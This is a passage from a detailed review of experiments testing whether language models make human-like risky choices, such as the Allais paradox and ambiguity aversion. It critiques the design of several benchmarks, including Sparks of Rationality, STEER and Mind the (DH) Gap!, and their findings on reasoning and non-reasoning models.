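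In the ambiguity question, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The model chooses an urn for a bet on red, then an urn for a bet on black. A strict preference for the known urn both times conflicts with Savage's theory, because it would require red and black each to have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. The independence axiom for lotteries doesn't cover this choice, because it applies to stated probabilities and the question gives none for the unknown urn.

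The remaining questions involve no chance. The narrow-framing question, which Bini and colleagues list under risk preferences, is whether the model would drive five minutes to save $5 on a calculator that costs $15 or $125. The discounting question compares $100 today with $110 tomorrow, and $100 in 30 days with $110 in 31 days.

The probability-weighting question offers some indirect evidence about the Allais problem. With Tversky and Kahneman's median values for gains, a 0.1% chance counts as about 1.4%, and the chance of $5,000 has about six times the utility of the sure $5. This predicts one half of the human answer, and their median values for losses predict the other. The same curve for gains also produces the usual violation in both of Kahneman and Tversky's problems. But none of the four larger models gave the human-like pair of answers in 100 attempts. This is evidence against these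 models weighting very small chances as people do, but not against their having a separate preference for certainty.

### Ties, option order and answers without working

In 18 of the 24 pairings of a larger model with a preference question, all 100 replies fell into the same category. Random variation therefore explains much less here than it could in Puutio and Do's results, but a consistent answer isn't always evidence of a preference.

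An agent that maximises expected value is indifferent between the options in both scenarios on diminishing sensitivity and both on probability weighting. It is also indifferent between the urns if it considers red and black equally likely in the unknown one. Bini and colleagues would classify some of its answers as human-like, although the agent was only breaking ties. GPT-4's human-like answers on diminishing sensitivity therefore don't contradict its expected-value calculations in the Allais problems, where one option always had the higher value.

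Option order could also matter. The printed prompt on ambiguity lists the known urn first in both scenarios, so a model that always picked the first option would score as human-like. This was the only question on which all four larger models gave the human-like answer in every reply. A better test would swap the order and pay $19 for winning with the known urn and $20 for winning with the other. If a model assigned both colours equal probability and still chose the known urn, it would be accepting a lower expected value to avoid ambiguity. The human-like answers on diminishing sensitivity and discounting require switching from one option to the other, so a fixed preference for one position can't explain them.

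The reply format also differs from the one GPT-4 used when it solved the Allais problems. Bini and colleagues asked for the choice first, followed by a confidence level, an explanation of under 50 words and a label for the type of reasoning. A language model writes these fields in order, so any calculation in the explanation comes too late to affect the choice. The results therefore show more about the models' quick answers than about what they could work out.

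### Newer and larger models

Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Across the four families, the newer large models gave human-like answers 27 percentage points more often than the older ones and rational answers 23 points less often. The larger models gave rational answers 33 points less often than the smaller ones. They also gave human-like answers 22 points more often, but this difference was not statistically significant.

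The belief questions showed the opposite trend. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. These questions have correct answers (one is about the probability of tails after 150 coin tosses that ended in heads), so a model that gets better at probability should do better on them. In the preference questions, the "rational" answer sometimes depends on an assumption about utility, so a more capable model won't necessarily choose it.

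The trend in preferences is based on only six questions and uncertain comparisons of model size. Bini and colleagues adjusted their standard errors for similarities among answers to the same question, but such adjustments are unreliable with so few questions. They also treated GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although it came out a year later, scored slightly higher on MMLU and has no published size. Most of the other sizes are unofficial estimates. The Llama 3 pair gives the clearest comparison, because Meta has published both sizes and the two models have similar architectures and training data.

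An investment experiment gives the trend only partial support. Six of the models decided how much to invest in each of 1,000 stocks after seeing their price charts. People in the original experiment invested more when visually prominent price movements were favourable. The smaller models tended to do the reverse, and the larger ones were closer to the human pattern. But on the main measure, only Claude 3 Opus clearly responded in the human direction. Even after adding the estimated effect of size, GPT-4's response was close to zero and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was slightly negative.

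### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues also told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on the preference questions and 3.3 points on the belief questions. Telling them to act as real-world retail investors lowered the share by 3.9 points on the preference questions and had no significant effect on the belief questions.

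With the rational-investor instruction, the models labelled their reasoning as analytical 11 percentage points more often and reported high confidence more often. When the analysis included these two measures, the instruction had almost no direct effect on preferences. Bini and colleagues infer that the instruction works through confidence and type of reasoning. But the models reported both after choosing, so the reasoning label may describe the answer they had already given rather than how they reached it.

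More detailed instructions did not help on the three questions from prospect theory. One prompt told the models to list the possible levels of wealth, assign each a utility, weight it by its probability and add up the results. Rational answers fell by about 10 points compared with the short instruction, though the estimate was too uncertain to show a real decline. The prompt asked for these steps in the reply, but if the reply format stayed the same, the models still had to choose before writing them. Puutio and Do propose a similar safeguard, in which expected utility theory constrains the model's chain of reasoning. This would be more likely to work if the model completed the calculation before choosing.

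Another prompt added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, including the certainty effect, and an instruction to avoid those mistakes. Rational answers fell by 29 points. Bini and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information. The summary may also have led them to imitate the human choices it described.

### Human feedback and the age of the models

Bini and colleagues conjecture that newer and larger models have more human-like preferences partly because their developers rely more on human feedback. They can't test this with their data, because they list all twelve models, including the older ones, as trained with human feedback and have no measure of how much each received. Earlier evidence is mixed. After feedback training, text-davinci-003's certainty score rose sharply, but Llama 2's survey answers became less human-like. A better experiment would compare versions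 of one model that differed only in their feedback training.

Bini and colleagues collected their data in 2024. Every model they tested is now more than two years old, and none was a reasoning model. It is unclear whether Puutio and Do tested any reasoning models, because the model names they give are too vague. OpenAI has used "mini" for both conversational and reasoning models, and DeepSeek has released both kinds.

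Some newer models still show a related human inconsistency called preference reversal, a tendency to choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on LessWrong, reports this tendency in an experiment with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, each at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. In the post's example, a business asks a model about two sales leads, one with an 80% chance of a $300 job and the other with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. The model recommends calling the safer lead first but values the other more highly. (The post describes the leads as equal in expected value, but they are worth $240 and $280.) Because preference reversal is a conflict between choosing and pricing, the experiment doesn't show whether these models would switch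 on an Allais pair.

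## Testing the axiom directly, with and without reasoning

An experimenter can also test independence directly by asking a model to choose between two lotteries, L and M, then asking again after mixing both with a third lottery, N. *Sparks of Rationality* included this test in a set covering the four axioms of expected utility theory, and found that models complied with the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. But the independence question printed in the paper is too easy to detect the violations that Allais found in people. A separate experiment in the same paper, on gambles and sure payments, gives better evidence of how a reasoning model treats risk.

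### Four axioms, four scores

The experiments included Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 models. Users can turn Qwen3's reasoning, or "thinking", on and off, which allows a comparison within a single model. For OLMo 3, the experimenters compared a thinking version with an instruction-tuned one, so differences in training could also affect the results. The experimenters always took the model's most probable next token instead of sampling.

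Each score is the share of cases in which a model satisfied the axiom. The last column of the table gives the score a model would get by choosing between the two options at random.

| Axiom | What the model had to do | Coin-flip score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | choose the same option when the order changed | 50% |
| Transitivity | avoid a cycle in three pairwise choices | 75% |
| Continuity | switch only once as the chance of the better prize rose | a perfect score is very unlikely |
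| Independence | make the same choice before and after mixing | 50% |

The transitivity figure is high because only two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle. An average over the four axioms therefore mixes scores with very different baselines.

The continuity test offered a sure $20 against a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, with p rising from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options. The test is closer to a measure of stochastic dominance, since each increase in p improves the gamble, and a model that has accepted it at one value of p should not go back to the sure $20 at a higher one. An agent that maximises expected value switches at 50%, the agent with square-root utility between 55% and 60%, and an agent with Tversky and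 Kahneman's median values for gains between 65% and 70%. All three pass, although the last commits the usual violation in both of Kahneman and Tversky's problems.

According to *Sparks of Rationality*, thinking models complied more often across families and sizes, while non-thinking models often failed even basic requirements. The paper calls the use of non-thinking models in economic settings "fundamentally ungrounded". That conclusion is too strong, because the prompts told the models to reply only with A, B or "Indifferent". Thinking models could work through the question before replying, but the others had to choose immediately. GPT-4 had no separate thinking stage either, yet it calculated Kahneman and Tversky's gambles correctly when it could write out the steps. The comparison is good evidence that reasoning before answering helps, but non-thinking models might gain much of the same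 benefit by writing out their reasoning.

### A question that Allais's subjects would pass

The printed independence question tells the model that its goal should be to maximise its monetary gain. It then offers two options:

- **Option A:** a 67% chance of $30 and a 33% chance of $10.
- **Option B:** a 67% chance of $20 and a 33% chance of $10.

The natural reading is that L is a sure $30, M is a sure $20, N is a sure $10 and the mixing probability is 0.67. A model that chooses $30 over $20 should therefore choose option A.

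Option A stochastically dominates option B, so the question has the same weakness as Tang and Kejriwal's questions about a watch and an egg. The options have the same chance of paying $10, and otherwise A pays $10 more. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose A, whatever their attitude to risk or certainty. Under rank-dependent utility, with any weighting curve w, option A leads by

w(0.67) × [u($30) − u($20)],

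which is positive as long as a 67% chance has some weight. A person who commits the usual violation would therefore pass, and so would a model that had learned the same preferences.

The problem affects every question in which L and M are both sure amounts, because mixing them with the same N always leaves one option dominant. A question tests more than dominance only if the choice between L and M involves a trade-off. For example, L could be an 80% chance of $4,000, M a sure $3,000 and N nothing. With a mixing probability of 0.25, the direct test becomes Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem.

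Even that change wouldn't be enough if the prompt still told the model to maximise its monetary gain. Most models would probably take this to mean they should calculate expected values, and a model that did so correctly would pass every time. The experimenters say they gave the instruction because they needed a known order of the lotteries before they could build the mixtures. Testing independence doesn't require one, because the model can choose between L and M first, and its choice between the mixtures only has to agree with that.

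The instruction does solve a practical problem. In another prompt, the experimenters asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, without giving it a goal. Its reasoning went back and forth over whether an AI could have preferences or receive money, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but its final answer was $30. An experimenter who leaves out the goal therefore has to check that the model treats the question as a choice between payoffs. The example also shows that a model's final answer can contradict its written reasoning.

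If a model fails the printed question after choosing $30 over $20, it has picked a dominated lottery or called the options equal. It may have misread the probabilities or doubted that the question applied to it. If the better option changed position, a bias towards one label could also explain the failure. None of these explanations involves a preference for certainty, since neither mixture is certain. A low score on such questions shows that a model is unreliable with simple gambles, but it is not evidence of a human-like violation of the axiom.

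Andrews reports widespread violations of the axioms that become less common with reasoning. If most of the independence questions resembled the printed one, the models improved on that axiom mainly by making fewer elementary mistakes, so the result would not mean that they shared the Allais paradox and that reasoning cured it.

The scoring rule is also ambiguous. *Sparks of Rationality* defines a violation as a reversal of the original preference, but describes the score as the share of cases in which the preference stays the same. A switch from option A to "Indifferent" would lower that score without counting as a violation. A model that chose among the three permitted answers at random, with equal probability, would score 33% if only identical answers passed and 78% if only reversals failed.

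A model could also pass by always answering "A" if the better option came first in both questions. The paper describes reversing the order for the completeness test but not for the independence test. This is a realistic concern because, in a separate task about unknown probabilities, the instruction-tuned OLMo 3 mostly chose according to the order of the options. It had at first looked indifferent in that task because the experimenters randomised the order.

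### The choice missing from Allais's problem

Allais's original pair tests independence less directly. His two decisions mix the same L and M, a sure $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, with different third lotteries, but the respondent never chooses directly between L and M. Lim and Strzalecki (2026) show in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* that if these two decisions are the only data, the usual answers satisfy independence "vacuously", because neither decision is a mixture of the other. A program that checked the axioms one at a time for direct violations would find none, even though no utility function fits the answers.

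Suppose an experimenter adds the missing choice, between a sure $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, as a third question. If a respondent with the usual pattern prefers the sure million, the axioms imply that they should also take the safer option in the matched pair, but they take the riskier one. If they prefer the 10-in-11 chance, the axioms imply that they should take the riskier option in the pair with the sure option, but they take the sure one. Either answer leaves a violation, but it shows which of the two mixtures changed the preference.

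The common-ratio problem needs no third question, because the options in its matched pair are already mixtures of the original ones. The usual answers therefore violate the axiom directly. This means the distinction between direct and implied tests separates Allais's two effects from each other, as well as Allais pairs from a test like the one in *Sparks of Rationality*.

Lim and Strzalecki propose a condition called strong independence to cover both cases. It compares how the probabilities change from one option to the other in each decision. If the changes in one decision are a positive multiple λ of those in another, the respondent should choose the corresponding option in both. The table applies this condition to three tests, with changes in percentage points.

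| Test | Change from the second option to the first | Same change in the matched decision | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allais: safer option, then riskier | +11 on $1 million, −10 on $5 million, −1 on nothing | +11, −10, −1 | 1 |
| Common ratio: safer option, then riskier | +100 on $3,000, −80 on $4,000, −20 on nothing | +25, −20, −5 | 0.25 |
| *Sparks of Rationality*: $30 option, then $20 option | +100 on $30, −100 on $20 | +67, −67 | 0.67 |

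In both of the older problems, the safer option gives up some chance of the best prize for a smaller chance of nothing. Reasonable people can disagree about whether this is worthwhile, so switching between the two decisions is informative. In the last row, the only change is that some probability moves from $20 to $30, which everyone should welcome.

When λ is 1, logistic noise alone should not change how often an expected-utility chooser takes the safer option. Lim and Strzalecki use this property to design an experiment in which such noise can't create a violation. This property also gives common-consequence pairs an advantage over common-ratio pairs, although common-ratio pairs test the axiom more directly.

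Asking more questions doesn't help test expected utility if no combination of answers could violate it. Lim and Strzalecki prove that when an experimenter draws the prizes at random from a continuous distribution, some utility function will fit the answers with probability one, whatever the respondent chooses. Each new question brings new prizes, whose utilities can be set to fit the answers. Rounded amounts could in principle make a violation possible. But in choices13k, a large set of human choices between gambles generated this way, the researchers found that among 4,741 people who had answered at least two questions, none had faced a combination of questions on which their answers could violate expected utility.

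Some combinations of choices violate expected utility theory only if utility is required to rise with money. In choices13k, 2,035 people faced a combination of questions that could reveal such a violation, and 414 of them committed one, based on each person's more frequent answer to a repeated question. Allais violations, by contrast, are inconsistent with every utility function, including those that fall as money increases. A benchmark for language models could likewise contain thousands of random gambles and have no chance of finding an Allais violation, so the experimenter has to include matched questions deliberately.

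### Qwen3 without a stated goal

A second experiment in *Sparks of Rationality* had no instruction to maximise money. Models chose between a sure payment of $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning a single prize. The gamble's expected value was within 15% of the sure payment, apart from small rounding differences. Crossing all the settings gives 320 combinations. The experimenters randomised the order of the options and used three wordings.

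With thinking on, Qwen3-4B usually took whichever option had the higher expected value, and its choices switched sharply around the point where the two values were equal. Models without thinking responded much less to the difference in expected value, and some of their curves were almost flat. A flat curve is hard to interpret as a preference, because a model that ignores the payoffs and gambles 40% of the time would also show no change in its share of risky choices across an Allais pair.

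This experiment could have detected human-like weighting of probabilities. An agent with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter values would take the sure payment in nearly every question, because it treats a 70% chance of a prize as worth only about 49% of that prize. Qwen3-4B clearly behaved differently. If it had strongly preferred certainty, it would also have accepted the gamble only at a noticeably higher expected value.

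The result can't exclude a small preference for certainty. Apart from rounding, the closest comparisons had expected values 5% apart, so the experiment would not detect a model's willingness to give up 2% for a sure payment. In Kahneman and Tversky's common-consequence problem, the gamble's expected value is less than 0.4% above the sure $2,400, so even a slight preference for certainty could produce the usual violation. In both decisions of the common-ratio problem, the riskier option's expected value is 6.7% higher, so Qwen3-4B would probably choose it each time if its behaviour extended to those probabilities. But every choice in the experiment included a sure payment, so it did not test choices between two gambles, like the matched decision in an Allais pair.

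The experimenters also fitted curves to the model's choices. They assumed a utility of x^ρ and used a weighting formula due to the economist Drazen Prelec,

w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α].

If α and β are both 1, the formula leaves probabilities unchanged. The fitted weighting curve for Qwen3-4B was close to a straight line, and ρ was close to 1. This agrees with the model's expected-value choices and with the earlier finding that GPT-4 did not distort probabilities for gains.

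With this formula, the common-ratio problem depends on α in a simple way. Taking logarithms and cancelling β turns the earlier condition for the usual violation, w(0.20)/w(0.25) > w(0.80)/w(1), into

(ln 5)^α − (ln 4)^α < (ln 1.25)^α.

The condition holds when α is below 1. At 1 the two sides are equal, and a value above 1 allows the reverse violation. Since a straight line means an α of about 1, the fit predicts neither violation for Qwen3-4B. However, the chances in the problem are 20%, 25%, 80% and 100%, so the prediction relies on extending the curve beyond the 30% to 70% range of the gambles.

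The fit can't fully separate utility from weighting. Under the two formulas, the sure amount that is as good as a probability p of winning G is

S = G × exp[−(β/ρ)(−ln p)^α].

Only the ratio of β to ρ affects this amount. An agent with α at 1 and both β and ρ at 0.88 would value every gamble in the experiment at its expected value, even though its utility is curved and it distorts probabilities. Linear utility and undistorted probabilities are the simpler explanation, but confirming it would require gambles with several prizes.

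Qwen3-4B's behaviour also depended on the prompt. When the experimenters told it to pretend to feel fear, it almost never gambled, and its fitted weighting curve became strongly convex, rising more steeply near certainty. Such a curve can produce the usual violation in Allais's original problem, as squaring the probabilities does. With the fear prompt, the model might therefore violate the axiom in that problem but still pass the question about $30 and $20, where one option dominates the other. The experimenters didn't give it any matched pairs, and the curve's exact shape is hard to estimate when a model refuses nearly every gamble. Still, the example shows that the printed independence question would be a poor way to detect such a change. Across the four axiom tests, emotional prompts lowered the scores only modestly.

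Qwen3-4B scored highly on four short axiom tests, but its expected-value choices did not carry over to all of its other decisions. Without any emotional prompt, it offered an average of $7.89 to buy ordinary objects such as mugs and notebooks, but was willing to sell the same kinds of object for $5.17. An agent that traded at those prices would lose money. Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance to one with an unknown chance.

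### STEER's questions with one right answer

In *STEER*, an older benchmark, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) gave every question a single correct answer. They divided economic rationality into 64 elements, from arithmetic to choosing well in games, drawing on axioms such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's and on famous experiments in which people depart from rational choice. For 49 of the elements, they wrote templates from which GPT-4 Turbo generated 24,500 multiple-choice questions in areas such as finance and medicine.

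This format suits some parts of the theory better than others. A question about a dominated option has a correct answer, but a choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000 does not. A test of independence can have a correct answer if it states a preference between L and M and asks what should follow for their mixtures, as Tang and Kejriwal's questions did. But someone whose own choices show the Allais violation could still answer such a question correctly.

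A model could also recognise a textbook example when a benchmark turns a human bias into a question with a rational answer, and get it right that way. Raman and colleagues let users decide what a good result is, so someone who wants to simulate people can reward a model for reproducing human biases.

They tested 14 models at temperature 0, from the 7-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4 Turbo. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat random guessing across the benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo was best on every element, but it did worse as questions got harder, and on the harder questions about games it did no better than chance. It may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions. Two people checked a sample and judged 98.5% of the questions valid, so errors in the questions probably don't explain the broad pattern, but the wording of valid questions could still favor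 the model that wrote them.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning generally improved their scores, especially on easier questions. In one version of the test, a model explained its reasoning and chose in the same reply, and in the other it explained first and chose in a second call. *Sparks of Rationality* also found that thinking helps. Raman and colleagues ran their tests before developers offered models with a dedicated thinking stage, and their ranking of models is now mainly of historical interest. A thinking model with 4 billion parameters can closely follow expected value in simple gambles, although the two sets of tests are too different to compare directly.

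### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Some benchmarks report results on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is easy to confuse with the independence axiom. In its usual form for individual choice, it says that adding a third option to a menu should not change the preference between the first two. If a diner prefers soup to salad, learning that the restaurant also serves pasta should not make them prefer salad to soup. This axiom applies to choices without any risk, and the new option is something the diner could order. In the independence axiom, N is part of both lotteries, and the respondent can't choose it separately.

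A respondent can violate either axiom while obeying the other. Someone who always chooses the available lottery with the highest rank-dependent utility never changes their preference between two lotteries because a third is added, but they can still commit the usual Allais violation. A shopper who always buys the second-cheapest wine will change their choice when a cheaper bottle is added, but that doesn't show how they would treat mixtures of lotteries.

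Raman and colleagues treat ignoring irrelevant alternatives as a basic skill that a model needs for comparing strategies in games. Upadhyay's *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* tests this axiom on four open models that recommend films, along with transitivity and two rules about how choices should change when a menu shrinks or grows. Violating this axiom could make a recommendation system unreliable, because the order of two films would depend on what else was in the list. It would not demonstrate the Allais paradox, since none of these axioms concerns mixtures of lotteries.

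## Twenty models on gambles altered to avoid memorised answers

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. They wrote gambles that resembled well-known ones from behavioural economics without copying them, so that models were less likely to have memorised the answers. Reasoning models chose much like an expected-value maximiser, but conversational models did not. No two of the gambles form an Allais pair, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about independence, based on how closely a model follows expected value.

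### Three pairs with no prize in common

Seven of the 20 are frontier models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, seven are open models, and six are intermediate training checkpoints of OLMo 3. Each model chose between options A and B in three pairs.

| Option A | Option B | Expected values | Closest question in Kahneman and Tversky's two problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 | common consequence, matched pair |
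| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | common ratio, with a sure option |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 | none |

Each pair also had a version in which the respondent loses these amounts instead of winning them. Some pairs are only lightly altered. The pair with prizes of 100 and 96 keeps Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities and divides their $2,500 and $2,400 by 25.

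A common-ratio or common-consequence test needs the same prizes in both decisions, but these pairs share only the outcome of winning nothing. With u(0) at zero, a respondent prefers option A in all three pairs if u(100)/u(96) is above 1.03, u(5,000)/u(3,500) is above 1.25 and u(7)/u(4) is above 2. A utility function that rises with money can meet or fail each condition separately, so every combination of answers fits some utility function. The losses don't provide such a test either, because they are different outcomes again.

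One more question for each pair would have tested the independence axiom directly. Mixing both options of the second pair with a 75% chance of nothing would give a 20% chance of 5,000 against a 25% chance of 3,500. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) does the same mixing for Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem. Multiplying the chances of 7 and 4 by five would give a 50% chance of 7 against a sure 4. Adding a shared 66% chance of 96 to the remaining pair would complete a common-consequence problem.

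### What agreement with expected value implies

A model can depart from expected value and still obey the independence axiom. The table compares the choices of three kinds of agent in the versions with gains. The last column uses Tversky and Kahneman's median values for utility and probability weighting.

| Prizes | Expected-value maximiser | Square-root utility | Median human values |
|---|---|---|---|
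| 100 or 96 | A | B | A |
| 5,000 or 3,500 | A | B | B |
| 7 or 4 | B | B | A |

The agent with square-root utility never violates independence, but it agrees with expected value in only one of the three pairs. Low agreement with expected value is therefore not evidence of an Allais violation.

High agreement with expected value is more informative. The median human parameter values predict the opposite choice from expected value in two of these three pairs. The same values produce the usual violation in both of Kahneman and Tversky's problems. A model that follows expected value in all three pairs therefore does not weight probabilities as the median person does.

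### Two groups of models

Ge and colleagues asked each question ten times at temperature 1, with the options in both orders and with three instructions about explaining the answer. They calculated how often each model chose a given option in each condition, then correlated these rates with those of the other models, the human participants and an expected-value maximiser.

The frontier models fell into two groups. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-value maximiser. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) all had correlations below 0.5 with it. Models in the same group had correlations above 0.8 with each other, while correlations between the groups were typically 0.6 or lower.

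People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with expected value, partly because Ge and colleagues chose gambles on which people tend to depart from it. But the conversational models also matched people poorly. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, at 0.42, and the reasoning models were further away.

Ge and colleagues define the correlation over all conditions, including many in which a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs replaced the stated probabilities. Every frontier model followed expected value less closely when given histories, so the correlations are probably higher for gambles with stated probabilities, the kind that Allais tests use.

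A model that picked the better option just 60% of the time in every condition would have a correlation of 1 with expected value, so a high correlation alone doesn't mean that a model nearly always picks the better option. The reasoning models were less noisy than that, since they usually gave the same answer when asked again.

Ge and colleagues also fitted utility and weighting curves to the choices, but these curves are a less reliable guide to what a model would do in an Allais problem. The fits used a utility of xᵃ and Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula with parameter γ. For GPT-5.1 and the described gambles, one version of the fitted model gives a = 0.87 and γ = 0.81, while another gives a = 1.33 and γ = 1.16. Both versions reproduce GPT-5.1's choices with a correlation of 1.00, yet they make different predictions for Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem. The table gives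 the value of the riskier option divided by that of the safer one, so a figure above 1 predicts the risky choice.

| Fitted values | With a sure option | In the matched pair | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.87, γ = 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.09 | usual violation |
| a = 1.33, γ = 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.12 | risky both times |

Ge and colleagues warn that their data may not determine these parameters. An expected-value calculation explains GPT-5.1's choices equally well and predicts no violation, but three pairs of gambles are too few to rule out the alternative.

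### Sensitivity to order and to losses

The order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models' answers but barely changed those of the reasoning models. In an Allais test, sensitivity to order could make a model that otherwise follows expected value violate the independence axiom.

Suppose such a model treats the option listed first as if it were worth an extra $100, and the gamble is listed second in both questions of the common-ratio problem. The gamble's $200 lead over the sure $3,000 shrinks to $100, so the model still takes it. In the matched pair, the gamble's $50 lead becomes a $50 deficit, so the model switches to the safer option. It commits the reverse violation every time, but would never do so if the gamble were listed first in both questions.

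As with text-davinci-002, averaging over both orders doesn't solve the problem, because the model would still take the gamble only half as often in the matched pair. In the common-consequence problem, the gamble's expected value is only $9 higher in both questions, so the order of the options would decide each answer. If the experimenter randomised the order separately for each question, half of all pairs would show a switch, divided equally between usual and reverse violations.

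Some newer open models have the same weakness. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), all the open models except Gemma 4 favoured the first option in a menu to some degree. That paper tests independence of irrelevant alternatives, not the independence axiom, but the bias would affect an Allais test in the same way.

Ge and colleagues also report that changing gains to losses affected conversational models more than it affected people or reasoning models. Their measure gives a perfect score to a respondent who reverses every choice when the amounts become losses, as an expected-value maximiser does. But someone who takes a sure gain of 3,500 and gambles to avoid a sure loss of 3,500, as people typically do, also gets a perfect score on that pair, and so does someone who flips a coin. A respondent who takes the safe option both times scores zero, although a risk-averse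 expected-utility maximiser could do the same.

In the fitted model for described gambles, people chose between losses almost at random, so their high score on this measure doesn't mean that they treated gains and losses rationally.

### Mathematical training or written reasoning

The open models allow comparisons between conversational and reasoning versions from the same family. Ge and colleagues fitted the logistic choice formula to the described gambles, with separate values of λ for gains and losses. A value near 0 means almost random choice, and they capped λ at 1,000.

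| Family | Conversational version, λ for gains and losses | Reasoning version, λ for gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 57 and 0.01 | 1,000 and 403 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 56 and 0.01 | 726 and 1,000 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 215 and 121 | 1,000 and 1,000 |

The reasoning versions were also much closer to expected value, and Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups. In the OLMo checkpoints, the two versions already differed after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and the later training stages had no systematic effect.

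However, the appendix notes that the conversational OLMo started from the reasoning version's fine-tuned checkpoint, so it had received reasoning training before its developers tuned it for conversation. If so, such training is not enough on its own, and a model's choices may depend instead on whether it works through the gamble before it answers. The comparison of Qwen3 with thinking on and off in *Sparks of Rationality* supports this explanation.

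Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models' choices closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. The prompt asked for the choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and justify the choice afterwards. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate explanations given before the choice from those given after it.

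Evidence from OpenAI's models suggests that training matters even without a separate thinking stage. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered 15 of these models a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an expected value of 10) against sure amounts of 5 to 15 tokens, with no reasoning outside the reply. The full-size models valued the gamble at 7.57 sure tokens in GPT-4.1, 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. The older models were closer to expected value when they explained their reasoning in the reply. The researchers suggest that newer models are more consistent because they are more likely to calculate expected value.

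This trend conflicts with Bini and colleagues' finding that newer models had more human-like preferences, but the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier and had to choose before explaining.

### Models released in 2026

The only Allais results found for 2026 models come from tests in which a model imitates a particular person. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia and colleagues collected more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans and used them to build "digital twins", language models that each answer new questions as one of those people would. In the Allais problem, all the twins chose the safer option, so they showed no switch.

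Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the test with other models. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B are from 2026, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is older. Zhang and Ma give the shares that chose option A in one question and option D in the other. In the usual lettering of the problem, A is the sure payment and D the riskier option in the matched pair, which implies these shares of risky choices:

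| Model | With a sure option | In the matched pair | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 9% | 45% | usual |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6% | 2% | reverse |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 5% | reverse |

Most of each model's twins chose the safer option in both questions, so no model violates independence under the strong test of Echenique and Tserenjigmid. The rise for DeepSeek V4-Flash is still large, whereas logistic noise alone would leave the two shares equal if the question has Allais's common-consequence form. The model may have been reproducing a human tendency, since its prompt told it to answer as the person in the profile. It also reproduced 11 of the 16 human effects in Zhang and Ma's tests, more than any other model.

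The two questions went to different twins, so the shares don't show whether any one twin would switch. A twin can also be a poor guide to the person it represents. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that twins can reproduce average human effects but give little information about which people differ from the average.

No published Allais test of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash could be found. Mikaelson and colleagues tested all three, but only on choices between even-chance gambles and sure payments. Their experiment can't reveal a common-ratio effect because it lacks a second probability, but it does indicate what could go wrong in an Allais test of these models.

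Swapping the options did not change the amount at which GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash switched to the sure payment. For Claude Opus 5, the amount moved by 0.95 tokens, nearly a tenth of the gamble's expected value of 10. In Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem, the sure $3,000 is about 6% below the gamble's expected value, so a similar shift could decide Opus 5's answer.

Models that follow expected value may also retain a slight preference for certainty. GPT-5.6 Sol's switching point of 9.5 tokens implies that it usually took the gamble over 9 tokens but not over 10, where the expected values are equal. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) similarly found that most of its models, which included GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took the gamble in only 10.8% to 38.1% of cases when the expected values were equal. Breaking ties this way doesn't violate independence, but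 a slightly stronger preference for certainty could violate it in the common-consequence problem.

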